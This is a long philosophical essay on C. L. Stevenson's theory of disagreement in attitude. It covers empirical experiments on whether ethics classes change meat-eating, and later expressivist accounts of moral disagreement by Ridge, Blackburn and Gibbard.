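Stevenson suspected that the distinction between moral convictions and ordinary preferences was unimportant. He imagined a monk who is convinced he has a duty to be chaste but constantly acts on his ordinary preferences instead. Stevenson thought we would be less interested in this monk's code of morality than in his "code of preference", and he decided to call any decision ethical if it makes an important difference to conduct. This broad definition makes it harder for him to say what distinguishes moral disputes from others. Two people can argue about whether the monk has a duty to be chaste, and their argument is a moral one whatever the monk prefers.

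Non-cognitivists still face this problem. *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* says that they will ultimately need to specify the relevant attitude for each type of moral judgement, since thinking an act right is different from thinking it good or virtuous. Guilt is an awkward attitude to start with because it is hard to distinguish from regret or embarrassment without saying that a person who feels guilty thinks she has done wrong. A non-cognitivist who says this is relying on the moral judgement to explain guilt, when guilt was supposed to explain the judgement.

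### Differences within and between societies

Stevenson thought that two people can use an ethical word in different senses and still disagree in attitude. In a wage dispute, the union might call a wage fair if it covers rent and food, while the company might call it fair if other firms pay the same. The union could then be right to call a wage unfair, and the company right to call the same wage fair. They could keep arguing even after learning that both statements are true, because the union condemns the wage and the company defends it. A cognitivist may reply that the two sides mean the same thing by "fair" but hold different theories of what fairness requires.

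Stevenson also argued from the variety of moral views. In *Ethics and Language*, he claimed that differences in temperament, social needs and group pressures would lead people "more directly and urgently" to opposed attitudes than to opposed factual beliefs. In his 1937 article, he had described how communities might come to hold different attitudes. One person calls something good, a second comes to approve of it and says the same to a third, and eventually the members of a community have more or less the same attitudes. Distant communities influence each other less, so their attitudes differ more.

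Beliefs can spread through a community in this way too. Children pick up their parents' religion, including its account of how the world began, from the same people who teach them what to approve of. Stevenson again compares attitudes with factual beliefs, so his comparison doesn't count against the view that communities pass on moral beliefs.

There is some evidence that differences in factual belief don't explain all moral differences. In a 1954 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandt, who had criticised Stevenson four years earlier, found that the Hopi and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes. He thought differences in non-moral belief could not explain this. In 1996, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett examined why certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic whites in the American South than in the North. They attributed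 the difference to a Southern culture of honour that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen. This fits Stevenson's suggestion that social needs shape attitudes.

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argue that the disagreement over such violence might well persist even if both sides knew all the non-moral facts and reasoned well. Realists answer that people who reflected more systematically on their moral views might come to agree. They also say that some differences between societies are only apparent. For example, if one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, each may be judging only what is right under its own conditions. If a real disagreement remains that no factual belief explains, realists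 can say that people in herding societies learned different moral beliefs, some of which are false.

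## How far can argument settle a clash of attitudes?

If opposed attitudes keep a moral dispute going, argument can settle it only by changing attitudes. Stevenson thought argument could often do this, because what people favour depends partly on what they believe, but he thought nobody could promise that it always would.

1. Scientific inquiry can, in principle, end a disagreement in belief.
2. When people change their beliefs about a thing, they often change their attitudes to it as well.
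3. So inquiry can end a disagreement in attitude to the extent that the disagreement is rooted in belief, meaning that it would end if the parties came to share their factual beliefs.
4. Nothing guarantees that every disagreement in attitude is rooted in belief.
5. So nothing guarantees that inquiry can settle every ethical dispute.

Stevenson asked whether two sides must agree if both use scientific methods exhaustively, consistently and without error. He took these methods to be the only rational way to support a belief, an assumption he said in 1941 he had no time to defend. Philosophers who think reason can discover moral truths directly will reject it. On their view, two people who share every scientific belief may still have something to reason about.

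### The cinema and the dole

In the 1937 article, A wants to go to the cinema and B wants to hear the symphony. Stevenson asked how they would argue if they were too intelligent just to shout. A might mention that Greta Garbo is on at the Bijou, hoping this will make B, who admires her, want to go. B might answer that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each offers a fact that the other can check. If B hadn't known about Garbo and now prefers the cinema, their disagreement was rooted in belief and ended when B learned she was on.

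B might also hear about Garbo and still prefer Beethoven. Or they might convert each other, so that A now wants the symphony and B the cinema. Whether a clash is rooted in belief depends on what people would want if they shared the facts, and they usually can't tell until they try sharing them.

In Stevenson's other example, A and B argue about whether a public dole, a state payment to people without work, would be good. A is sympathetic by nature and B is not. Stevenson thought that even if they discovered everything the dole would lead to, A might still call it good and B call it bad, because of this difference in temperament. He then changed the example so that A is poor and unemployed, B is rich, and each is mainly concerned with his own interests. They might again know all the same facts and want different things.

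In the version about sympathy, B may be cold partly because he has no idea what it is like to worry about the rent every month. If A can tell him, some of their disagreement was rooted in belief after all. Stevenson could reply that B may know perfectly well how the poor suffer and still not care.

The version about money avoids this difficulty, since both men can know exactly what the dole would pay A and cost B. But if B opposes it only because of his tax bill, many people would say he has no moral objection to it. The example suits Stevenson's broad use of "ethical" better than a narrower one.

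### A hope without evidence

Stevenson became more cautious about how often disagreement in attitude is not rooted in belief. In 1937, he said there was little reason to believe that all of it is. In an essay written in 1941, he claimed only that it is logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, with no errors and no missing evidence, and still disagree in attitude. They might do so because of their temperaments, early training or social status. He declined to say how likely this was. By 1950, he suspected that reasoning would often lead people to value the same things, but he found it difficult even to weigh the probabilities.

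Anyone who claims that science can always settle disputes about value must assume that inquiry can always bring people to share their beliefs, and that shared attitudes will always follow. Stevenson called this a heuristic maxim, a working assumption people adopt because expecting to agree keeps them looking for the facts they differ over and continuing arguments they might otherwise drop. He thought agreement reached this way was more likely to last than agreement produced by a rousing speech. But he also wrote that the assumption was "wholly without any proper foundation of probability". The assumption may be useful even if inquiry cannot settle every dispute.

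Stevenson was right that a useful hope is not evidence. But by the same standard, he had not shown that any actual dispute was impossible to settle by argument. The possibility of such a dispute is enough to support his conclusion that ethics is not a branch of science, since it means that scientific methods can't be guaranteed to settle every moral dispute. It gives people in a dispute no reason to stop arguing. In a 1968 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that people should admit that some things they approve of may not be right, because there may be reasons they haven't considered. Admitting this also encourages the other side to keep talking.

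Stevenson was more confident that people could make up their own minds than that they could settle disputes with each other. A person torn about an action can bring more and more of his attitudes to bear on it, and they are very unlikely to balance exactly. Two people in a dispute can't rely on this, because each may have no inner conflict and they may still want opposite things.

Stevenson's theory does not promise that argument will bring agreement, but he argued that no other theory could promise it either. Suppose a philosopher gives "good" a new definition and proves to everyone that the dole fits it. Whether people will then favour the dole is the same psychological question as before. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a theory of ethics to guarantee agreement, but a cognitivist may want to claim only that one side is right, whether or not the other side ever admits it.

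### What counts as a reason

In *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson defined a reason as any statement of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that whether a reason supports a judgement depends on whether the hearer believes it and whether it changes what the hearer favours. He called such a statement a reason even if the hearer rejects it, though not necessarily a "valid" one.

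Stevenson thought that facts support ethical judgements in the same way that reasons support commands, by connecting the thing under discussion with something the hearer already favours or opposes. When someone says "Close the door" and adds "We'll catch cold", the second remark gives the hearer a motive to close the door, if he minds catching cold. It doesn't prove the command or make it more probable, as evidence might do for a factual claim.

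In a 1962 lecture, Stevenson contrasted "reasons for approving" with reasons for believing. A supporter of socialised medicine might say that it would improve public health, free poorer people from worry and cost taxpayers less than they expect. Anyone can test these claims by ordinary methods, but no rule of logic leads from them to approval of the policy. Stevenson called this step nonlogical, meaning that logic neither supports it nor rules it out.

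Logic can still matter to the argument. Suppose Smith calls a policy good and partly means that it spares the poor. If Jones shows that the policy heavily burdens the poor, he contradicts something she said. If Smith wasn't thinking about the poor when she praised the policy, Jones contradicts nothing she said, but she may still turn against it because she dislikes policies that do that. Stevenson also counted appeals to authority and facts about how someone came to hold an attitude as reasons.

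### Reasons that ought not to count

Stevenson's definition is broad enough to cover the club membership that turned Brandt's man against socialised medicine. Stevenson replied to Brandt that calling a reason relevant can itself be an ethical judgement, so the definition doesn't commit him to endorsing the man's reasoning. But the reply doesn't explain what people are doing when they judge that the club ought not to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Stevenson never addressed this in any detail, though he made a start on it in the 1962 lecture.

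There, Stevenson imagined a Mr. Asothersdo, who has accepted a bribe and says that he did nothing wrong because many of his associates did the same. People who reject this excuse can accept that his associates took bribes. According to Stevenson, they are making the ordinary ethical judgement that taking a bribe is no less wrong when others do it.

He made the same point with a dispute over a steeply progressive income tax. Mr. Pro favours the tax because it would fall mostly on the rich. Mr. Con agrees that it would, but thinks this counts against the tax, since the rich already pay so much. Neither has caught the other in a false statement or a logical mistake. They disagree about whether the rich should bear more of the burden, and so about whether the fact counts for or against the tax.

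On this account, saying that a reason justifies a judgement is itself a judgement, so it might seem to need its own reason, and so on without end. Stevenson answered that people would be unable to justify anything only if they began by distrusting all their attitudes. In ordinary life, they start with attitudes they trust and use reasons to redirect them. His answer seems fair, since people can't justify all their factual beliefs at once either.

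A drawback of Stevenson's answer is that if Mr. Pro and Mr. Con disagree about what a fact justifies, they have no neutral method for deciding, because choosing a method would mean taking a side. Stevenson saw this in the case of a pacifist who says that people should avoid war even if they lose their freedom, since a nuclear war would kill millions of innocent people. To decide whether that reason justifies his conclusion, people have to decide whether war or the loss of freedom would be worse.

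Stevenson can therefore agree with Brandt that the club is irrelevant, but only as a participant in the argument, expressing his own attitudes. This will not satisfy a critic who thinks the club would be irrelevant whatever anyone's attitudes were. The reply also adds another kind of dispute that shared facts may not settle, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about which ones should matter.

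### Moving speech, arbitration and giving up

Stevenson held that when a clash is not rooted in belief, there is no rational method for ending it, though there may be another "way". In the dole example, A might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that B feels a sympathy he never had before. Stevenson classed this as persuasion, along with the use of emotionally loaded words. He saw no reason to scorn it, and thought that people's personalities grow through this kind of contact with others. But he doubted that emotional impact alone would often change an attitude for good. An ethical judgement usually exerts just enough pressure to start an argument, and the reasons that follow do more to change attitudes.

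In practice, the two are hard to separate. Someone who hears a moving speech about poverty also learns about poverty. If B changes his mind, he may not know whether it was because of what he learned or how A put it.

People can also end a dispute without coming to favour the same thing. The union and the company in Stevenson's wage dispute might go to arbitration. This requires some agreement in attitude, since both sides must prefer an unfavourable ruling to continued deadlock, but the union may accept the arbitrator's figure and still think it too low. If the two sides can't agree even to arbitrate, they may give up hope of settling the matter peacefully. People also change one another's attitudes by force or bribery, but Stevenson was interested in what they can do with words.

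Blanshard thought that general acceptance of a theory like Stevenson's would be "an international disaster". Even if he was right, that would not make the theory false. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson admitted he could not guarantee that unopposed dictators would fail to reshape moral codes. He concluded that people who value altruism must fight for it, using the words "right" and "wrong" and supporting them with clear reasons, or leave those words to their opponents.

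### Experiments on teaching meat ethics

As Stevenson said, psychology has to settle whether shared information and argument bring people's moral attitudes together. For a long time there was little good evidence on this. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, a draft review, Schwitzgebel found only four studies that bore directly on behaviour, two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion.

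*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2020) reports a controlled experiment at the University of California, Riverside, that tested whether students who studied the ethics of eating meat would buy less of it. Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected that they would. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. In earlier research, he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but reported eating it about as often.

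The experiment involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. For one week, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film advocating vegetarianism.

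About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out small snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups.

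The receipts are better evidence of attitudes than the questionnaire is. A cognitivist could say that a student who ticks "unethical" is reporting a moral belief, but a student who stops buying hamburgers has probably become more opposed to eating them. Another measure showed no such change, however. The researchers sent every student a $10 restaurant voucher. Only a third of the students used it, and 10% of the users in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan item.

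It was also unclear what had influenced the students. All the teachers who led the meat discussions were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, and some told their students what they ate. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one teacher's students to 59% among another's. Some students may have been following their teacher or reacting to the film.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate these influences. This time all 730 students studied Rachels's article, under teachers with varied diets, and about half also saw the film, which includes graphic footage from factory farms. Among those who answered questionnaires both before and after, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film made no detectable difference to opinion. Afterwards, 51%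 of the film groups agreed, compared with 56% of the other groups. Opinion also shifted among students whose teachers had described themselves as non-vegetarian.

Receipts were available for only 113 of these students. Among their purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while there was no such drop among 226 students outside the classes. The drop may have been larger among students who had seen the film.

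The footage is the part of the experiment most like Stevenson's moving speech, and opinion changed just as much without it, which is some evidence that students were responding to reasons. The evidence is limited because the questionnaires had no untaught comparison group and a discussion class can influence people in ways other than by giving reasons. Students whose teachers described themselves as vegetarian agreed with Rachels more than students whose teachers said they were not. At the end of one class, when students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, one student stood up and announced a decision to do it, which seemed to encourage others.

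These experiments support Stevenson's claim that argument can change attitudes, but they provide little evidence that it brings people's attitudes closer together. In the later experiment, students answered on a scale from −3 to +3. Their average answer moved towards Rachels's view, from −0.15 to +0.48, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread around the average, hardly changed, from 1.66 to 1.61. The students remained about as far apart from one another as before. With 54% now agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, the class was more evenly split than at the start.

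Argument may also move people away from the view it defends. The charity groups in the 2020 experiment read an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to buy luxuries with money that could save someone's life. Afterwards, they were slightly less inclined than the meat groups to say that they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors suggested that the students may have resented the challenge, or may have understood better how much they would have to give up. If the second explanation is right, changed beliefs altered their attitudes, though not in the direction Singer wanted.

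It is uncertain how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020), who taught economics students at Occidental College about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly rose back to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. The Riverside researchers had hoped to follow their own students for a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it.

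Eating meat is also a favourable topic for this kind of experiment. The researchers chose it partly because students' opinions about it were likely to be unstable, and because most philosophers who write about it agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. People might shift less, or in different directions, on an issue where their opinions are firmer and experts are divided.

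The results also don't show whether the disagreement that remained was rooted in belief. Students who still saw nothing wrong with factory-farmed meat may have doubted that the animals suffer as much as Rachels says, or they may have accepted everything he says about the suffering and cared less about it. The questionnaires covered moral opinions and intentions, not beliefs about farms. To investigate Stevenson's question directly, researchers would have to find students who had come to share those beliefs and see whether they still disagreed.

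## Do opposed attitudes always make a disagreement?

Both players in a tennis match want to win, and only one of them can, yet hardly anyone would say that they disagree. Bernard (2025), in *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists*, uses this example to explain why Stevenson added his motive condition. Tennis players don't normally want to change or challenge their opponents' wish to win, so they don't disagree under that condition.

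In *Disagreement* (2013), Michael Ridge argued that the condition leaves Stevenson with a dilemma. If he keeps it, he must deny that some people disagree when they clearly do. If he drops it, he must find disagreement in tennis matches and many other cases where there seems to be none. Ridge agrees with Stevenson that moral judgements consist at least partly in attitudes, so he wanted a better account of how attitudes can disagree. He returned to the subject in *Impassioned Belief* (2014).

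### People who have never heard of each other

In a passage that Bernard quotes, the philosopher John MacFarlane wrote that the ancient Greeks disagreed with the ancient Indians about whether to burn or bury the dead, even before Herodotus and other travellers made this known to them. MacFarlane concluded that disagreement depends on people's attitudes to the matter itself, not on their attitudes to each other. Under the motive condition, the Greeks and Indians began to disagree only after travellers reported the difference and somebody minded it.

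People who know each other's views may also be happy to leave them alone. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley (2021), in *Disagreement without belief*, give the example of a dying relative who believes in an afterlife. Someone who doesn't believe in one disagrees with the relative but may have no wish to say so. A person can even want the other side to stay wrong. In Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, Sauron tricks the king of Númenor into thinking his people would gain by attacking Valinor. Sauron knows the attack would destroy them, and he wants the king to keep believing the lie.

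Those are disagreements in belief, but Ridge made the same point about attitudes by altering Stevenson's example of two men planning dinner. In Ridge's version, the men have to eat together but hate each other. Each expects to get his choice of restaurant and looks forward to the other's misery there. Neither wants to change the other's mind, because a companion who liked the restaurant would spoil the pleasure. Ridge said it would be odd if adding hatred to the story made it less plausible that they disagree. He thought the motive condition made Stevenson's position absurd, and he mostly discussed the position without it.

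Stevenson's defenders read the condition as a test for the activity of disagreement, and Ridge similarly distinguishes disagreeing with someone from having a disagreement with them. But on this reading the state of disagreement consists only in opposed attitudes, so the tennis players are in that state and Stevenson faces the other side of the dilemma.

Not everyone is sure that strangers with opposed attitudes disagree. In the comments on *Chapter 6* (2014), an online summary of the chapter on disagreement in Ridge's book, one reader imagined two people on planets too far apart for them ever to make contact. One thinks exercise is obligatory and the other thinks it is forbidden. The reader was unsure whether they disagree, and suspected that anyone who thinks so is unknowingly picturing them in conversation. Ridge replied that this might come down to different intuitions.

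If the two strangers held opposite beliefs about the age of the universe, at least one of them would be mistaken, however far apart they lived. Opposed attitudes have no such obvious flaw when the people who hold them live far apart. The Greeks and Indians might even both get what they want. If each people cares only about how to treat its own dead, their attitudes conflict no more than those of the man who loves olives and the man who hates them. MacFarlane's example counts against the motive condition only if each people favours its own practice for everyone.

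### Football, dogs and make-believe

Without the motive condition, two people disagree in attitude whenever no outcome could satisfy them both. Ridge thought this definition was far too broad. If one person wants Wolverhampton Wanderers to win and another wants them to lose, at least one of them will be disappointed, but they may agree about which team plays better, and each may think it perfectly reasonable to support the other side. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley add the examples of countries fighting over land and of burglars who are trying to steal the same diamond but have no obvious subject to disagree about.

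Restoring the motive condition would not exclude every such case. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Higher-Order Expressivism*, considers a badminton player who cares more about an easy victory than a good game. She would like her opponent to let her win, so she has a motive for altering his attitude, but the two still don't disagree. The condition therefore excludes some people who disagree and includes some who don't.

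Ridge's next case is a dog, Fido, who wants to go for a walk when his owner wants a quiet evening at home. Some people would call this a disagreement, but even they would probably find it a less clear example than a quarrel between a husband and wife about whether to go out. Stevenson's account does not explain this difference, since the dog's and the owner's wants are as opposed as the couple's.

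Ridge also asked why only certain states of mind can disagree. One mathematician may suppose, for the sake of a proof, that there is a largest prime number, and a colleague may suppose that there isn't. One child may imagine that the sofa is a ship, and another that it is a castle. In each pair the contents conflict, but nobody speaks of disagreement in supposition or in fantasy. For beliefs, Shemmer and Bex-Priestley point to a ready explanation, that beliefs aim at truth. When two beliefs conflict, at least one fails in that aim, whereas a supposition can be false and still serve its purpose. Stevenson can't explain disagreement in attitude this way, because desires don't aim at truth either.

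Stevenson could say that desires, unlike suppositions, lead people to act, so clashing desires cause practical trouble between them. That fits his interest in how people deal with their disputes. But burglars or badminton players can also act on clashing desires, and sometimes cause each other a great deal of trouble, without necessarily disagreeing.

### Brutus and Caesar

Opposed desires don't always make a disagreement, and people can also disagree without them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed the second point with an example. On the Ides of March, Brutus wants Caesar to go to the Senate, where Brutus and his fellow conspirators plan to kill him. Caesar intends to go, so the two men want the same thing, but Brutus thinks Caesar ought to stay at home, given Caesar's own interests. *Expressivism and collectives* (Ridge 2018) quotes Gibbard's explanation: "To disagree with his decision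 I don't need to be against it."

Brutus is making an agent-relative judgement, which is about what a particular person has reason to do given that person's own position or interests. Such judgements are common in games. A chess player may see that her opponent ought to move his knight but have no reason to tell him. If he thinks he ought to move his queen instead, they disagree about his best move, while both hope he moves the queen. The motive condition would only make their disagreement harder to explain, because she doesn't want him to change his mind.

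Chess and the interests of tyrants fall outside ethics, which was Stevenson's subject, but similar cases arise within it. As Ridge notes, philosophers commonly understand special obligations to family and friends as agent-relative too. Suppose two mothers have sons competing for the last place at a good school. The first thinks that the second ought to do everything she can for her own son, but hopes that she does nothing. If the second decides that she is morally bound to withdraw her son, they disagree about her duty, although both now want her to withdraw him.

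A Stevensonian could try treating these judgements as preferences about what to do in someone else's place. Brutus prefers that, if he were Caesar, he would stay at home, while Caesar prefers to go. But Ridge pointed out that both preferences can be satisfied, since one concerns what Brutus would do in Caesar's place and the other concerns what Caesar does. The account therefore still doesn't explain their apparent disagreement.

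### Blackburn on smoking in the house

Two philosophers had already tried to improve on Stevenson. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn compared moral disagreement to a disagreement over household rules. If he permits smoking in his house and someone else forbids it in hers, they needn't disagree about anything. But if he is inclined to permit it in the house he shares with his wife, and she is inclined to forbid it, they do disagree, because they can adopt only one of these policies. Blackburn thought that people who discuss ethics are in the couple's position, because they have to live together and so need to settle some things in common.

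This explains why football supporters can differ without disagreeing. They don't have to agree on a winner, because the players will decide that. The explanation works less well for people who lead separate lives. Bernard objects that the ancient Greeks and Indians had no shared matter to settle, so it is unclear why they disagreed.

Blackburn allowed that people who don't need to coordinate sometimes can't agree to differ, because some differences are too serious to tolerate. This covers someone who reads about torture in a distant country and can't dismiss it as a foreign custom. It doesn't yet cover people who have never heard of each other, since nobody can refuse to tolerate an unknown practice. Blackburn could say that the Greeks would have objected if they had known, but his account would then depend on a hypothetical reaction rather than a real need to live together. His account also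 doesn't help with Brutus and Caesar, who already favour the same policy about where Caesar should spend the morning.

### Gibbard on being in Caesar's shoes

Gibbard's account does cover Brutus and Caesar. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he proposed that to judge that something is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it if one is in that situation. People make such plans even for situations they know they may never face. When Sherlock Holmes decides what his landlady Mrs Hudson should do, he is planning what to do if he is in her whole situation. Brutus may likewise plan to spend the morning at home if he turns out to be Caesar, while Caesar plans to go in that same situation. On Gibbard's account they therefore disagree, whatever either of them wants Caesar to do.

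The account also distinguishes differences in taste from disagreements. If one diner orders ice cream and his friend doesn't, each has a plan for his own situation, which includes his appetite. The one who orders may agree that going without is the thing to do for someone with his friend's appetite. Similarly, opposing football players can agree that trying to win is the thing for each of them to do.

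Gibbard held that someone can plan for being Julius Caesar, even though nobody else could have been Caesar, because the plan is for what might turn out to be true for all that person knows. He was as sure as he could be that he wasn't Caesar, but he could still consider what to do in the remote event that he was wrong.

Gibbard also saw a more serious difficulty, which is that Brutus and Caesar may simply have different plans, as they might have different hair colours. Ridge pressed this point in the discussion of *Chapter 6* with Gibbard's own example of a binge drinker, who plans not to drink if it is Saturday and he craves a drink. Another binge drinker plans to drink in that situation. Each plan is about the person who has it, so both men can carry out their plans. The same seems true of Brutus and Caesar, because only one of them can ever be Caesar on the Ides of March.

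Gibbard's reply began with one person making plans over time. If she decides on Monday to take a job and on Tuesday to refuse it, she has to treat the two decisions as conflicting. If she saw them as merely different, Monday's plan would still be open to her on Tuesday, and she could never settle anything. Gibbard thought much the same holds between people. Someone who consults a friend with good judgement and finds that the friend would do otherwise should treat this as a disagreement, because one of the plans may be flawed. Thinking together in this way helps people manage what he called "the chess of life".

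Ridge objected that this makes disagreement depend on there being some point in sharing plans, and sometimes there is none. If each side thinks its own judgement sound and the other's hopeless, they may learn nothing from comparing plans. Gibbard hoped such impasses would be rare. But Bernard observes that we may disagree most with the people whose plans we would never consider adopting, such as amoralists.

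Ridge also objected that a planner might get the same benefit by merely pretending to disagree with her earlier self, which would leave open whether she really does. He added that Gibbard can't just use "disagreement" to mean disagreement in plan, because Gibbard was supposed to show that clashing plans count as disagreement.

One reader in the online discussion thought Ridge had misread the argument. On this reader's interpretation, having incompatible plans for the same situation is all it takes for two people to disagree. The talk of thinking together explains only why such disagreements matter and often lead to disputes. The reader cited a later article in which Gibbard imagines Wilberforce, a perfectly coherent man who denies that there were ever dinosaurs. Gibbard says that people disagree with Wilberforce even though nobody could gain anything by arguing with him.

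Ridge accepted that Gibbard's texts point both ways, but he didn't think Wilberforce helped. "There were dinosaurs" and "there were no dinosaurs" contradict each other, so nobody needs a special argument to show that people who believe them disagree. An argument is needed for contingency plans, because they don't obviously contradict each other. Ridge has the stronger argument here. If disagreement in plan is the whole account, Gibbard still has to explain why the two drinkers are opposed and not just different. In places he seems to have declined to do so, since he also wrote that he takes disagreement to be primitive, meaning that he doesn't explain it in terms of anything else.

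In his 2018 article, Ridge added a problem about judgements of groups. Many people think that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq in 2003. On Gibbard's account, each of them has a plan for what to do in the United States' circumstances, which include being a country. Ridge argued that people have no such plans. People who intend something normally believe that they intend it, and almost anyone would be baffled if asked what they plan to do if they are a nation-state. Someone might wake from a dream to find that he was Superman all along, but nobody could wake up as the United States, because there is nothing it is like to be the United States. Ridge didn't claim that this refutes Gibbard outright. If Ridge is right, though, clashing plans can't explain why two people disagree about the invasion.

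### Disagreement in prescription

Ridge kept Gibbard's idea that disagreement has to do with sharing views about what to do, but he replaced the actual point of sharing them with a hypothetical exchange of advice. He called this disagreement in prescription. On his definition, which Bernard gives in full, two people, A and B, disagree in prescription about what D should do in circumstances C if and only if, under conditions of "honesty, full candour, and non-hypocrisy", A would advise one course of action in C, B would advise another, and D could not rationally combine the two.

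A and B can be the same person at two times, so a woman who once planned to retire at sixty and now thinks the plan was foolish can disagree with her earlier self. D can be a third person or one of the two advisers, so Caesar can count as advising himself.

Honesty requires the advisers to mean what they say, and full candour requires them to mention everything relevant to the decision. Without these requirements, advice would be a poor guide to what people think. A poker player, for example, may tell her opponent to raise when she knows he ought to fold. Under Ridge's conditions she would have to tell him to fold, even though she wants him to raise.

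Non-hypocrisy means, roughly, that advisers recommend only what they would be ready to do themselves in D's circumstances. It would be somewhat insincere to say "I advise you to resign, though I would never do it in your place." This clause connects advice to the adviser's own motives, which matters to Ridge because he thinks moral judgements consist partly in attitudes.

The word "would" distinguishes the account from Stevenson's and Gibbard's. The two disagree if they would give conflicting advice if they gave honest advice. Neither has to want to change the other's mind, and neither has to gain from the conversation.

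Finally, the advice conflicts if D would be irrational to follow all of it. Ridge counted inconsistent beliefs and inconsistent intentions as irrational in this sense. If one friend would advise a man to go to the cinema tonight and another would advise him to stay in and work, he can't coherently intend to do both. This answers the worry about the two drinkers, because D would have to follow both pieces of advice, while no one had to adopt both drinkers' plans.

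The cases from earlier come out as follows.

| Case | Honest advice | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Greeks and Indians | One people would advise burning the dead, the other burying them | Yes, even if neither has heard of the other |
| Rival football supporters | Neither has any advice that the other would contradict | No |
| Dog and owner | It is hard to guess what a dog would advise | Unclear |
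| Opposite suppositions or fantasies | Neither side would be advising anyone to share them | No |
| Brutus and Caesar | Brutus would advise Caesar to stay at home, and Caesar would advise himself to go | Yes, though both want him to go |
| The couple and smoking | One would advise permitting it in the house, the other forbidding it | Yes |
| Someone at an impasse with an amoralist | Each would give advice that the other would ignore | Yes |

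Most of these results seem right, and the uncertain result about the dog is an advantage, since people are uncertain about that case too. The result for the Greeks and Indians depends on what they would advise. If each people would tell strangers to keep their own customs, they don't disagree, which also seems right. The account also works easily for the invasion of Iraq, because people often give governments advice without imagining themselves as a government.

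The two diners who hate each other are harder to classify. Each wants to go to the restaurant he prefers. But if one gave the other candid advice that took the other's tastes into account, he might admit that in the other's place he would insist on the other's restaurant. Their advice would then agree, as the chess players' might. By Ridge's definition, the diners disagree only if each is advising the two of them as a pair and would honestly tell the pair to go where he wants. Yet Ridge used these diners against Stevenson as a plain case of disagreement.

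### Why beliefs can disagree and daydreams can't

Ridge wanted a single explanation for disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The advice discussed so far has been about what to do, but he thought that people also advise one another about what to believe, usually by asserting something. If a reliable friend says that the bridge is closed, she presents this as true and so gives her hearer a reason to believe it. Someone who says that the bridge is open is urging the opposite belief on the same hearer, who can't consistently accept both. Bernard suggests that this extends to degrees of confidence, since "I wouldn't be so sure" is also advice.

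According to Ridge, suppositions and fantasies are different because expressing one isn't a way of advising others to adopt it. He doubted that people can directly express a fantasy, rather than say what they believe about it. The summary in *Chapter 6* questions this. A father telling a bedtime story seems to express the fantasy itself, and he wants his children to share it.

Storytellers can also seem to disagree. Suppose one says that Noddy, a character in children's books, will turn to crime when he grows up, and the other says that he will stay honest. The summary concedes that they may really differ in belief, since each has a view about what would suit the character. This concession helps Ridge, but the father still seems to be inviting his children to imagine something, and it needs explaining why an invitation to imagine is so unlike advice to believe.

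Another question in the summary is how the account applies to judgements that don't recommend any action. One critic may call a painting jejune and sloppy while another calls it youthful and daring, without either telling anyone to buy it. Perhaps each is advising people to believe something about the painting, or to feel something when they look at it. Advice to believe something would bring the dispute close to an ordinary disagreement in belief. Advice to feel something has the same drawback as Stevenson's imperative "do so as well", because people can't simply decide to follow it.

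### Which comes first, the advice or the disagreement?

A reader in the online discussion raised a worry about Ridge's definition. People would give conflicting advice because they disagree, so the conflicting advice can't explain the disagreement. For example, if two doctors would recommend different drugs because they disagree about what is wrong with the patient, it would be strange to say that their different recommendations explain why they disagree. The reader thought the worry was perhaps not very serious.

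Ridge could compare disagreement to fragility. A vase is fragile if it would break when struck, and people still say that it broke because it was fragile. Similarly, two people might disagree because they are disposed to give conflicting advice, and that disposition might explain the advice they give. But we can still ask what it is about the structure of the glass that would make the vase break. Expressivists likewise need to explain what makes the advice from two attitudes conflict, and Ridge's definition alone doesn't explain this.

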